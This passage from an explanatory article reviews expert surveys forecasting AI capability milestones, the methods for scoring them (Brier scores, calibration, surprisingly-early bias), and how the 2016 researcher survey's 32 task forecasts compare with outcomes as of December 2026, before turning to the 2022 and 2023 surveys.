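# Expert forecasts of AI capability milestones, and how accurate they have been

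## What a milestone forecast says and how it can be scored

An AI capability milestone is a specific task that artificial intelligence (AI) either can or cannot yet do, such as beating professionals at a given game, folding laundry as well as a person, or proving a theorem that a journal would publish. Expert forecasts of these milestones are numerical predictions of when AI will reach them. Since about 2012, academics and research institutes have collected such predictions through surveys, forecasting tournaments and public websites. Enough of the forecast dates have now passed to check the predictions against events. This is difficult because most of the predictions are probabilities spread over decades, and the date when a single milestone is reached is only weak evidence of whether those probabilities were accurate.

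"Expert" covers several kinds of people here. Most of the older surveys went to researchers who had published at the main machine learning conferences. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurring survey, LEAP, with a wider membership: highly cited computer scientists, staff of AI companies, economists, and policy researchers at think tanks. All of these experts know the subject, but none had to show skill at forecasting to be included. Superforecasters did, either by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or by doing very well on a public site, Good Judgment Open. Both contests dealt with geopolitics, so a superforecaster's record is mostly about world affairs.

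Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organization RAND, find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give knowledge of AI relative to skill at forecasting. Forecasting websites such as Metaculus and Manifold add another group, enthusiasts who chose to take part. Sarma and colleagues warn that this group may lean towards technologists with a particular outlook, and that its good record on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to unprecedented events.

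### The forms of answer

Surveys can ask about a milestone, such as AI folding laundry as well as a person, in two ways. A fixed-probabilities question asks for the years by which the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. A fixed-years question asks how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both give points on the same curve, the cumulative probability that the milestone has been reached by a given year. Someone who gives 2032 as the 50% year should therefore answer "50%" when asked about 2032. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report of a 2016 survey of researchers, calls the two framings logically equivalent but reports that respondents did not treat them as equivalent. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), each participant saw only one framing and gave three pairs of year and probability, to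 which the analysts fitted a smooth curve.

Some questions that ask for a year include a condition, which is easy to omit when quoting the answer. Panelists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work). They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. If a panelist answers 80% and then gives 2050 as the even-odds year, their overall probability that it happens by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and the year at which that probability reaches 50% is later.

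Some forecasts instead give a range for a future score, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems for AI systems. The respondent gives percentiles for the best score achieved by some date. Answers of 60, 75 and 85 for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles mean the respondent sees a one-in-four chance that the best score will be below 60 and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 85. The grader checks where the actual score fell relative to these percentiles and doesn't have to judge whether AI "can" do a task.

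### What a group's median leaves out

Reports usually summarize a group's forecasts with the median, which has half the answers above it and half below. The median is useful because forecast dates can't be earlier than the present but have no upper limit, so a few enormous answers can distort the mean. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives an example from the 2023 survey, where the mean answer to one question was hundreds of thousands of years away and the median was decades away.

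The median forecast doesn't show whether forecasters are individually uncertain or disagree with each other. Three forecasters might all give 2040 as their 50% year, each allowing for anything between 2030 and 2070. Another three might give 2028, 2040 and 2090, each sure to within a couple of years. Both groups have a median of 2040, but the first three agree that the date is very uncertain, while at least two of the second three are badly wrong.

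Where respondents give ranges, an analyst can separate each person's own uncertainty from the disagreement between people. Under the law of total variance, the variance of the pooled forecasts equals the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. If one forecaster expects a benchmark score of 60 and another expects 80, each with a standard deviation of 10, the average individual variance is 100 and the variance between the two means is also 100. The pooled variance is therefore 200, half from each source. Across the LEAP questions that allowed the calculation, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement.

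Adamczewski therefore urges analysts never to publish a median year alone. He recommends giving the years by which the typical expert sees a 20% and an 80% chance of the milestone, along with the range that covers the middle half of respondents. He also warns that the 95% band in earlier plots of the researcher surveys is easy to misread. That narrow band around the average curve shows how precisely the survey estimated the average. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole plot.

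### The Brier score and calibration

The usual way to score yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, where *p* is the forecast probability, from 0 to 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Here are five invented forecasts whose deadlines have passed.

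| By the deadline, AI can… | Probability given | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| beat professionals at a card game | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| transcribe speech as well as a person | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| fold laundry as well as a person | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| prove a publishable theorem | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| write a top-forty song | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.51, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.102. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33. With only five forecasts, one surprise can change the score a lot. If the song had reached the charts, its squared gap would have been 0.81 and the score would have been 0.262, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

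The score rewards honest forecasts, so it is suitable for deciding how much to pay forecasters. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first part is zero only when the forecaster states what they believe. Statisticians call such a rule proper, and Murphy and colleagues tie their panel's accuracy prizes to rules of this kind, whereas the earlier researcher surveys paid the same however the forecasts turned out. The second part, *q*(1 − *q*), is luck. It is largest for toss-ups, so scores on two different sets of questions are not directly comparable. If the probabilities in the table were all exactly right, the expected score would still be 0.158, so the actual score of 0.102 is partly luck.

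Calibration is a separate test of how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of many events a 30% chance, about 30% of them should occur. The top three forecasts in the table average 73%, and two of the three came true; the bottom two average 15%, and neither did. This is about as good a match as five forecasts can show, but so small a sample proves almost nothing. It takes roughly ninety independent questions to distinguish, by two standard errors, a forecaster whose events happen 70% of the time from one whose events happen 60% of the time.

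Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being informative. Someone who answered 40% to all five questions would be perfectly calibrated, since two of the five events happened, but the answers would give no indication of which two were more likely. Their Brier score would be 0.24. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a paper on testing AI systems as forecasters, argues more generally that calibration can penalize useful forecasting, and adds that Brier scores put too much weight on questions with a high base rate.

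### When a wrong date counts against a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives 2026, 2032 and 2045 as the 10%, 50% and 90% years for a robot to do laundry, and a robot does it in 2028. That is four years before the median year, but it falls between 2026 and 2032, a period to which the forecaster gave a 40% chance. These percentages imply that half of all milestones should arrive before their median year, and one in five should arrive outside the range from the 10% year to the 90% year. A forecaster who honestly gives wide ranges will miss the median year nearly every time, often by a lot.

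A single event can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Many respondents in the 2023 survey gave such answers, according to Adamczewski. For other forecasts, an event can only support one forecast over another. If one forecaster gave a milestone a 10% chance and another gave it 50%, its arrival favors the second by a factor of five, which is notable but far from decisive evidence.

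Strong evidence against a group of forecasts requires many milestones, with errors consistently in the same direction. If a forecaster were well calibrated, the probability of 18 or more of 20 milestones arriving before their median years would be about one in 5,000. Another approach is to move every date by a common factor and score the forecasts again. Levermore (2023), which graded the 2016 survey for the research group Rethink Priorities, tested versions that put every milestone 1.2 or 1.5 times later or sooner than the experts had. If a shifted version had scored much better, the experts' forecasts would have been biased in the direction opposite to the shift.

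That one-in-5,000 figure assumes that the 20 milestones are independent, and AI milestones often are not. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, brought progress in essay writing, coding, translation and factual question-answering at the same time. If ten milestones each have a 20% chance and are independent, the chance that all ten arrive is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on a single breakthrough that itself has a 20% chance, they arrive together one time in five, and a forecaster who missed them made only one mistake. For less extreme cases, a standard formula says that *n* outcomes with an average correlation of *r* carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Twenty milestones with an average correlation of 0.5 therefore carry about as much information as two independent ones. Likewise,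 a forecaster who got ten language milestones right may have made only one correct judgment about language models.

### Milestones that have not come due

In 2026, the question "Will AI do this by 2040?" may already have been answered yes, but it can't be answered no until the deadline passes. Anyone who tallies the answers known so far will therefore find only milestones that AI has reached, and will tend to conclude that forecasters predicted them too late.

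Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrates the effect by simulating 100,000 events with random deadlines and a forecaster who knew the exact probability that each would occur in time. He checked calibration at ten successive dates. At every date but the last, events had happened more often than the forecaster predicted, and the discrepancy disappeared once all the deadlines had passed. Lehmann also collected 2,018 settled Metaculus questions in August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines still to come, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. Long-range AI questions are far more exposed to this bias because most of their deadlines are still ahead.

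A fair score leaves out every forecast whose deadline has not passed, even when the answer is already known. This can take years, and the ten-year forecasts from the 2016 survey fell due only in 2026. Lehmann prefers to collect a whole distribution over time at the start, so that a grader can read off the probability for any date. Suppose a forecaster gave each of 20 milestones a 20% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2040. By 2026 four have arrived, all well before their median year. A list of only those four suggests that the forecaster was too cautious, but four is exactly the number expected from 20 milestones at 20% each. If twelve had arrived, it would be fair to call the forecaster too cautious, though a common cause might explain many of the arrivals. In both cases the score should include the milestones that did not arrive, which number sixteen in the first case and eight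 in the second.

Three points on a curve only roughly describe a whole distribution, and the grading date usually falls between them. Levermore rounded down in these cases, so where the experts gave 10% at three years and 50% at ten, he counted their forecast at five and a half years as 10%. He concedes that this makes the experts look more conservative than they were.

### Feasible, or publicly done

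The 2016 survey asked when tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best resourced labs could build a system to do them in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents were told to ignore whether any lab would. This is a sensible question about the state of the technology, but the answers are hard to score, because a task may be feasible even if no lab has done it, or if a lab has done it without making it public. Levermore could look only for public demonstrations. To allow for the year of building, he compared the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what had been demonstrated by six and a half years. He still thought his count of milestones reached was probably too low, and the top of his 90% confidence interval for that count was about twice the bottom.

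A later survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked instead when milestones would be "achieved and made public". A grader can check that more easily, but the forecaster must also predict what labs will choose to attempt and disclose, as well as what they could build. Comparing the surveys without accounting for the wording may make it look as if forecasters changed their minds when the question had changed. The dates can be even further apart when forecasts cover how a capability is used. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it has measurable effects on society. They point out that a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

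Careful wording reduces disputes about whether a forecast was right but does not eliminate them. The LEAP organizers write the resolution rules, which set how a question's outcome will be decided, before anyone answers, so that people with opposite views cannot both claim afterwards to have been right. They still had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because so many panelists misread it. Artificial general intelligence has no agreed test, so the Forecasting Research Institute made the outcome depend on whether more than half of its own panelists agree that it has arrived. A forecaster answering that question has to predict both the technology and the other panelists' judgment.

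## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, ten years on

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts and four colleagues wrote to the researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, in 2015. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, appeared in a journal in 2018. Readers mostly cite it for its forecast date for human-level AI, which is still decades away. The questionnaire also covered 32 much narrower tasks, and the median forecast dates for 28 of them had passed by the summer of 2026.

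To avoid attracting only people with strong views, the team left the subject out of the invitation and kept the survey to about 12 minutes. They also looked up 399 researchers who had not replied. On average, these researchers had more citations than the respondents (4,528 against 2,741) and had spent longer in the field (11.1 years against 8.6). The team considered these differences small. The forecasts therefore came from slightly more junior researchers, but neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI.

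Each respondent saw a random four of the 32 tasks, in one of two wordings. Between 24 and 52 people considered each task, split between the two wordings, so a typical median is based on fewer than 20 answers.

### What the researchers predicted

Thirteen of the tasks concern language or music, from transcribing speech to writing a bestselling novel. Eight concern games, three image understanding, two coding, three mathematics and physics, and three robots. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording of the tasks, which often differs importantly from the short labels. For example, the translator only has to match someone who speaks both languages but has no skill at translating, the StarCraft player has to work from a video of the screen, and the synthetic voice has to fool an expert listener.

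The researchers who gave years expected AI to manage most of these tasks within ten years. The median forecast was later for only four: deciphering a new language from one parallel text (2036), writing the novel (2046), the Putnam mathematics competition for undergraduates (2051) and producing publishable theorems (2066). For fifteen others the median was exactly ten years, which suggests that many people chose a round number.

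The other half of the respondents gave the chance of each task being feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, and they were much less optimistic. Their median ten-year chances add up to about 13 feasible tasks by mid-2026. Interpolating linearly between the first group's 10%, 50% and 90% years gives about 18. For phone banking, the first group's answers imply a 90% chance and the second group's 40%. For a good high-school history essay, the chances are 65% and 25%. AI Impacts reported that people gave later forecasts when asked for a probability. Levermore checked ten of the tasks and found this pattern in only five, but it holds for more than 20 of the full 32.

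The forecast dates, and therefore any judgment that they were early or late, also depend on how the answers are combined. For beating professional game testers at every Atari game, the median of the years respondents gave is 2026. The original paper averaged everyone's probability curves, which puts the 50% point in early 2025. *Forecasting AI Progress*, the follow-up to the 2016 survey, instead summarized each person's curve with two parameters and took the median of each parameter, which puts the same forecast in late 2033.

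### Levermore's score

Levermore used the questions that asked researchers to give years. In February 2023 he judged that AI had accomplished 10 of the 32 tasks, while the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. These were grouping unfamiliar images, showing a filmed scene from a new angle, transcribing speech, sorting long lists, writing simple Python programs, three kinds of question answering, explaining game moves, and poker.

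The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. When Levermore shifted every forecast later by a factor of 1.2 or 1.5, the score worsened to 0.25 or 0.27. Shifting them earlier by the same factors gave 0.24 and 0.29, and shuffling them at random among the tasks gave 0.31. He concluded that the researchers had been fairly accurate about both the overall pace and which areas would move fastest.

Some sources cite a score of 0.19, which comes from Levermore's first version. Two days after publication, he changed two verdicts, marking StarCraft as unmet and the explanation of game moves as met. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores the same whether or not the milestone is met. The whole increase came from the explanation of game moves, to which the researchers had given a 10% chance.

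The score of 0.21 is no better than that of someone who gave all 32 tasks the same probability, 10 in 32. Knowing that 10 tasks would arrive takes hindsight, but spreading the researchers' own expected total of nine evenly over the tasks gives almost the same score, 0.22. The researchers forecast the total well, and it was not obvious in 2016. The shifted dates also test the total, since moving every date mainly changes how many tasks should have arrived.

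Predicting which tasks AI would achieve is a separate skill, and the evidence for it is thin. After Levermore's rounding, 24 tasks had a forecast of 10%, and AI had met six of them. It had met three of the seven tasks at 50%, and the single task at 90%, which was poker. AI met a larger share of the tasks with higher forecasts, which improved the forecasts' score slightly, but they lost about as much because AI met a quarter of the 10% tasks. Using linear interpolation instead of rounding the probabilities down gives a score of 0.22, which is no better.

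His shuffle also exaggerates the forecasters' skill, because he ran it only once and happened to get a poor score. The average score over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine would do as well as the real forecasts.

One disputed judgement can affect the score as much as the researchers' knowledge does. Levermore counted the history essay milestone as unmet because he could find no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks. A reader commented on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* that they had asked ChatGPT for an essay on whaling and the industrial revolution, the survey's own example. The reader said a history teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a solid pass but not a high grade. Counting the milestone as met would have raised the score to 0.24, worse than the constant forecast.

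### Alexander's grading

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (*Asterisk*, June 2023), the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander compared the date of each achievement with the survey's median forecast. He credited AI with Levermore's ten tasks and the essay-writing task. Levermore thanks Alexander for comments on his draft, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

Alexander counted six tasks that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later, and found the accuracy "mind-boggling". Only the catapult game Angry Birds was still unmet after the date by which respondents had given it a 90% chance. A strict count would make eight tasks late, because his table dates three achievements within a year after their medians and lists five unmet tasks whose medians had passed by the end of 2022.

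A deeper problem with the even split is that all six early tasks had medians in 2026, and no task with a 2026 median could yet count as late in 2023. But Alexander lost most of his confidence because of how researchers answered the same questions in 2022.

His favorite example, the forecast that AI would be able to write the essay by 2023, also depends on which figure he used. The original paper's abstract gives 2026, and the respondents who estimated probabilities put the chance of success by that year at only 25%.

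*Forecasting AI Progress*, which appeared before these two gradings, used a stricter count. It credited only two milestones, Atari and poker, as achieved by January 2022, when 3.9 were expected. Chance could easily explain a gap of that size. Neither Levermore nor Alexander accepted the Atari result.

### The 32 tasks in December 2026

The table gives the median answers to both wordings. "Met" means an AI system has publicly done the task or something clearly harder, and a question mark means a reasonable grader could disagree.

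| Task | Years to 10%, 50%, 90% | Median date | Chance within ten years | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***Language and music*** | | | | |
| Decipher a new language from one parallel text | 10, 20, 50 | 2036 | 20% | Not shown |
| Translate speech, learning from subtitled films | 5, 10, 15 | 2026 | 30% | Not tried as worded (?) |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 3, 7, 15 | 2023 | 50% | Met, 2023–26 |
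| Phone banking | 3, 6, 10 | 2022 | 40% | Not shown (?) |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 5, 10, 20 | 2026 | 65% | Met, 2022 |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 5, 10, 15 | 2026 | 50% | Met, about 2025 (?) |
| Answer simple factual questions | 3, 5, 10 | 2021 | 50% | Met, 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 5, 10, 15 | 2026 | 50% | Met, 2022 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 4, 10, 17.5 | 2026 | 40% | Met, 2022 |
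| High-grade history essay | 2, 7, 15 | 2023 | 25% | Met, 2023 |
| Top 40 song | 5, 10, 20 | 2026 | 27.5% | Not shown (?) |
| Song that passes for a given artist's | 5, 10, 20 | 2026 | 60% | Not shown (?) |
| Bestselling novel or story | 10, 30, 50 | 2046 | 1% | Not shown |
| ***Games*** | | | | |
| Poker, World Series standard | 1, 3, 5.5 | 2019 | 70% | Met, 2019 |
| All Atari games | 5, 10, 15 | 2026 | 50% | Met, 2020 (?) |
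| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2, 5, 10 | 2021 | 40% | Not shown |
| StarCraft II | 2, 5, 10 | 2021 | 70% | Not shown |
| Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | 2020 | 90% | Not shown |
| Go with a human amount of practice | 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | late 2024 | 10% | Not tried |
| A random game after ten minutes' play | 5, 10, 15 | 2026 | 25% | Not shown (?) |
| Explain moves to a layman | 5, 10, 15 | 2026 | 30% | Met, 2022 |
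| ***Images*** | | | | |
| Group images into unfamiliar classes | 2, 4.5, 6.5 | late 2020 | 50% | Met, 2021 |
| Recognize an object from one picture | 4.5, 8, 20 | 2024 | 25% | Met, about 2025 (?) |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 5, 10, 20 | 2026 | 50% | Met, 2021 |
| ***Coding*** | | | | |
| Learn to sort very large numbers | 3, 5, 10 | 2021 | 50% | Met, 2022 (?) |
| Simple algorithms in Python | 3, 10, 20 | 2026 | 50% | Met, 2021 |
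| ***Mathematics and physics*** | | | | |
| Match the best in the Putnam competition | 15, 35, 55 | 2051 | 5% | Met, 2025 |
| Theorems fit for top journals | 10, 50, 90 | 2066 | 5% | Met, 2026 (?) |
| Find the physical laws of a virtual world | 5, 10, 20 | 2026 | 20% | Not tried as worded (?) |
| ***Robots*** | | | | |
| Fold laundry at shop speed | 2, 5.5, 10 | late 2021 | 55% | Not shown (?) |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 5, 10, 15 | 2026 | 57.5% | Not shown |
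| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km in a city | 5, 10, 20 | 2026 | 30% | Unsettled (?) |

In total, 17 tasks have been met, though five of those are doubtful. Nine were met well before their median forecast dates, six within about a year of them, and two later. Of the 15 tasks still open, 13 are past their median dates, and two, the new language and the novel, are not yet due.

The milestones that arrived earliest relative to forecast were in mathematics. The Putnam result came about 25 years before its median forecast, and publishable theorems came about 40 years before theirs. It is still uncertain whether the theorem milestone has been met, because the task requires AI to prove such theorems routinely and to choose them itself. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer the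 prediction seemed to have clearly failed, but a closer look made the result more ambiguous.

### Language and music

Machine translation reached the survey's milestone somewhat later than forecast, and the evidence that it has done so is now strong. Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares systems on the same texts, and in some language pairs annotators mark every error. *REBEAL* (2026) ranks the human reference translations in these contests alongside the machine translations and finds that the human versions are no longer the best. Reference translations are a higher standard than the bilingual amateur of the survey. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organizers have had to look for harder material. Professional annotators in that contest judged whole documents of several paragraphs,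 which is closer to real work than judging single sentences.

Casual impressions of translation quality may be unreliable. Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month, and *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the more natural machine text sounds, the harder its important errors are to find. This weakens the testimony of satisfied users more than it weakens the WMT results, which come from people paid to look for errors.

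OpenAI released its transcription system Whisper in September 2022, and in the company's own tests on English it came close to professional transcribers. The survey's standard was only the level of a typical person, so 2022 is a fair date for the transcription milestone, about four years earlier than forecast. However, the task also included accents and background noise, which Whisper handled less well at first. The standard for reading aloud is harder to check. Cloned voices now regularly fool ordinary listeners, but the survey required a recording that an expert listener couldn't tell from a voice actor's, and a good recording of one paragraph is weak evidence that a system could read a whole book as well.

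The three question-answering tasks and the essay all depend on the same development. Alexander reports that judges credited ChatGPT, released in November 2022, with five of the survey's tasks at once, so these successes are closer to one surprise than to five. That date seems too early for the factual questions, because the survey required better answers than those of an expert with internet access, and the first ChatGPT could not search the web and often invented facts. Later models can search and cite sources, so these tasks can safely be counted as achieved by 2026. The essay was settled within months of ChatGPT's release. Levermore wrote in the comments on his post that GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably met the standard, although he did not rescore it.

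The researchers gave a 90% chance that AI could do phone banking by 2026. Banks do use voice bots, but the task requires service as good as a human operator's, without annoying customers more. Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision in August 2025. The best labs might be able to do better than one bank did, so this task is marked with a question mark.

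The song tasks are hard to judge because success depends on the public as well as the music. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by the AI-generated act Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads. A few thousand sales can be enough for that, whereas the survey's task referred to the national Top 40. A song only had to be "good enough to reach" the Top 40, so it might qualify without charting, but there would be no way to confirm that. The task of imitating a particular artist is similarly hard to judge. Software can clone a singer's voice, but the task required a complete song that experienced listeners could not tell from the artist's own new work.

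Survey respondents expected AI to be able to decipher a newly discovered language by 2036. In the closest public test, in 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 translated into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. The materials included a full grammar book and a word list, while the survey allowed only one text in two languages.

### Games

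The poker forecast looks the most accurate. Its median was three years, and in July 2019, three years and a few weeks after the survey, Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University announced that their program Pluribus had beaten top professionals at Texas hold 'em. However, the survey asked about play good enough to win the World Series of Poker. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Atari early* points out that a tournament is partly luck, and that such programs do not exploit weak opponents as a professional would. But beating strong players over many hands is better evidence of skill than winning one tournament.

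Graders disagree about whether the Atari milestone has been met. In March 2020 the AI company DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard benchmark. In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) compared this result with the survey's wording. For at least 49 of the games, the baseline came from a professional tester who had only about two hours' practice on each game, and scores posted online are often higher. The survey said "all Atari games", of which there are hundreds, but researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a longer list, so a method that wins at all 57 would probably win at most of the rest. Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible, six years before its median forecast date. "Met" seems the better verdict, because the survey asked about feasibility and Grace's reasoning is more detailed than the bare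 "false" in Levermore's table.

DeepMind's AlphaStar came close to meeting the StarCraft milestone in 2019, when it reached the game's top league, above 99.8% of ranked players. But DeepMind did not show that it could beat the very best players half the time, and AlphaStar received data from the game's interface instead of a video of the screen. DeepMind then moved on to other problems.

Nobody seems to have seriously tried to master Go with only a human amount of practice. The survey put Lee Sedol's lifetime total at about 50,000 games. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero played itself about 4.9 million times, roughly a hundred times as many games, before surpassing the program that had beaten him. Labs have little reason to use fewer games, since machines can play millions of them cheaply. The 20-minute Atari task has come closer to being met. In 2021 EfficientZero passed the human baseline on a typical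 game after two hours of play, six times the limit.

Of the forecasts that failed, the researchers were most confident about Angry Birds, giving AI a 90% chance of beating people at it within six years. Alexander found that people were still beating programs in an academic competition in 2023. No large lab has made a serious effort, so the failure may reflect labs' priorities more than their abilities. AI could explain game moves earlier than forecast, partly because the explanation only had to feel concise and complete to a layman.

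### Scoring the ten-year forecasts

Levermore scored the survey too early to use the answers that gave the chance of a milestone within ten years. Under the verdicts in the table, those answers have a Brier score of 0.29, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The score would be 0.25 if every doubtful verdict went against AI and 0.36 if every one went in its favor. The forecasts from the other wording, read off at ten years, score 0.32 under the main verdicts and at best 0.27 if all the doubtful ones go the same way.

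The overall number is again reasonable. The two wordings implied about 13 and 18 tasks, and AI has met 17, or somewhere between 12 and 25 depending on the doubtful cases. The ranking has almost no value. On average, the respondents who gave probabilities put a 42% chance on the tasks that AI went on to meet and a 38% chance on the rest. By group, with the doubtful cases setting the range:

| Group | Tasks | Expected within ten years | Met | Range |
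|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and music | 13 | 5.1 | 7 | 6–11 |
| Games | 8 | 3.9 | 3 | 2–4 |
| Images | 3 | 1.3 | 3 | 2–3 |
| Coding | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 1–2 |
| Mathematics and physics | 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Robots | 3 | 1.4 | 0 | 0–2 |

Levermore noted in 2023 that AI was progressing faster than forecast in text and code, but slower in games and robotics. Progress has since outpaced the forecasts in mathematics too, where the researchers had expected the least progress. Their 2016 forecasts may have reflected what AI was succeeding at then. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the survey opened, and large language models did not yet exist.

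The forecast dates show the same weakness. AI has met eight of the fifteen tasks with a median of exactly ten years, which is about the half that the forecasts implied. If the earlier dates were as accurate, it would also have met ten or eleven of the thirteen tasks with earlier medians by now, but it has met seven. Nine of those thirteen have passed the dates by which respondents gave them a 90% chance of being met, and AI has met only four of the nine.

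Some of that overconfidence may only reflect the wording of the question, which used the word "feasible". A determined lab might have managed three of the five failures (StarCraft, Angry Birds and the 20-minute Atari task) within a year. Counting them as feasible would bring the total to seven out of nine, close to what the researchers predicted.

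## The 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, keeping nearly all of the questions. They received 738 responses in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, which made the 2023 survey the largest of AI researchers up to then. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in October 2025, covers both rounds. Readers mostly cite the paper for the researchers' combined forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. The questionnaire defines HLMI as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2047 date depends heavily on how the team worded the question and combined the answers.

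The team ran the survey again in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defended the method in October 2025, still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the newest published answers were by then two years old.

### Recruitment and participation bias

In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, because another survey was using the other half. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. It collected about 21,800 names and ended up with 18,459 working email addresses. The response rates were 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

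Before the main mailing in 2023, the team offered $50 to one small group of researchers and nothing to another. The group offered money replied substantially more often, so the team offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation. The questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes. Each person forecast four of 39 tasks, and each task received about 250 estimates. In 2016, a typical median was based on fewer than 20 answers.

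A low response rate distorts the forecasts only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Sarma and colleagues warn that these surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. The survey team tried to prevent this by describing the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Few respondents seem to have been enthusiasts for the topic, since only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022.

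The team also looked up public information about 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate. Neither citations nor years in the field made a significant difference to forecasts of HLMI, so the shortage of senior researchers probably matters little.

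Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, but they were underrepresented because people with that background replied at 84% of the overall rate. Correcting for this would raise their share of the sample from about 39% to 46% and bring the forecast date forward by less than a year. The shortage of industry researchers is harder to correct for. The few who knew about the leading labs' unreleased work might have given quite different answers from others in industry, and comparing public profiles would not reveal that.

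The 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML gave almost the same forecasts as those from the four publication venues added that year, so the additions probably don't make the two rounds hard to compare. The two groups' HLMI dates differed by three months, and their dates for most tasks differed by less than seven months. The largest difference on any task was four and a half years, for beating professional testers at every Atari game.

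### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone. In 2023, 206 people gave impossible answers in which the probability fell over time, such as a lower chance of success within 20 years than within 10. The team discarded those answers but kept answers of "never" and recorded them as 100 million years. Three such answers among 390 are enough to lift the mean above 750,000 years.

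The team then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. A gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%, and two numbers control its shape. The team chose the two numbers that minimized the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. It then averaged the probabilities from everyone's curves for each future year. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

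That year can be far from the median answer. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each estimate how many years it will take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. Ana answers 1, 5 and 17, Ben answers 5, 30 and 100, and Chloe answers 6, 40 and 133. The simplest kind of gamma curve closely fits all three sets of answers. On this curve, the probability after *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the person's 50% answer.

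| Years after the survey | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 21% | 16% | 37% |
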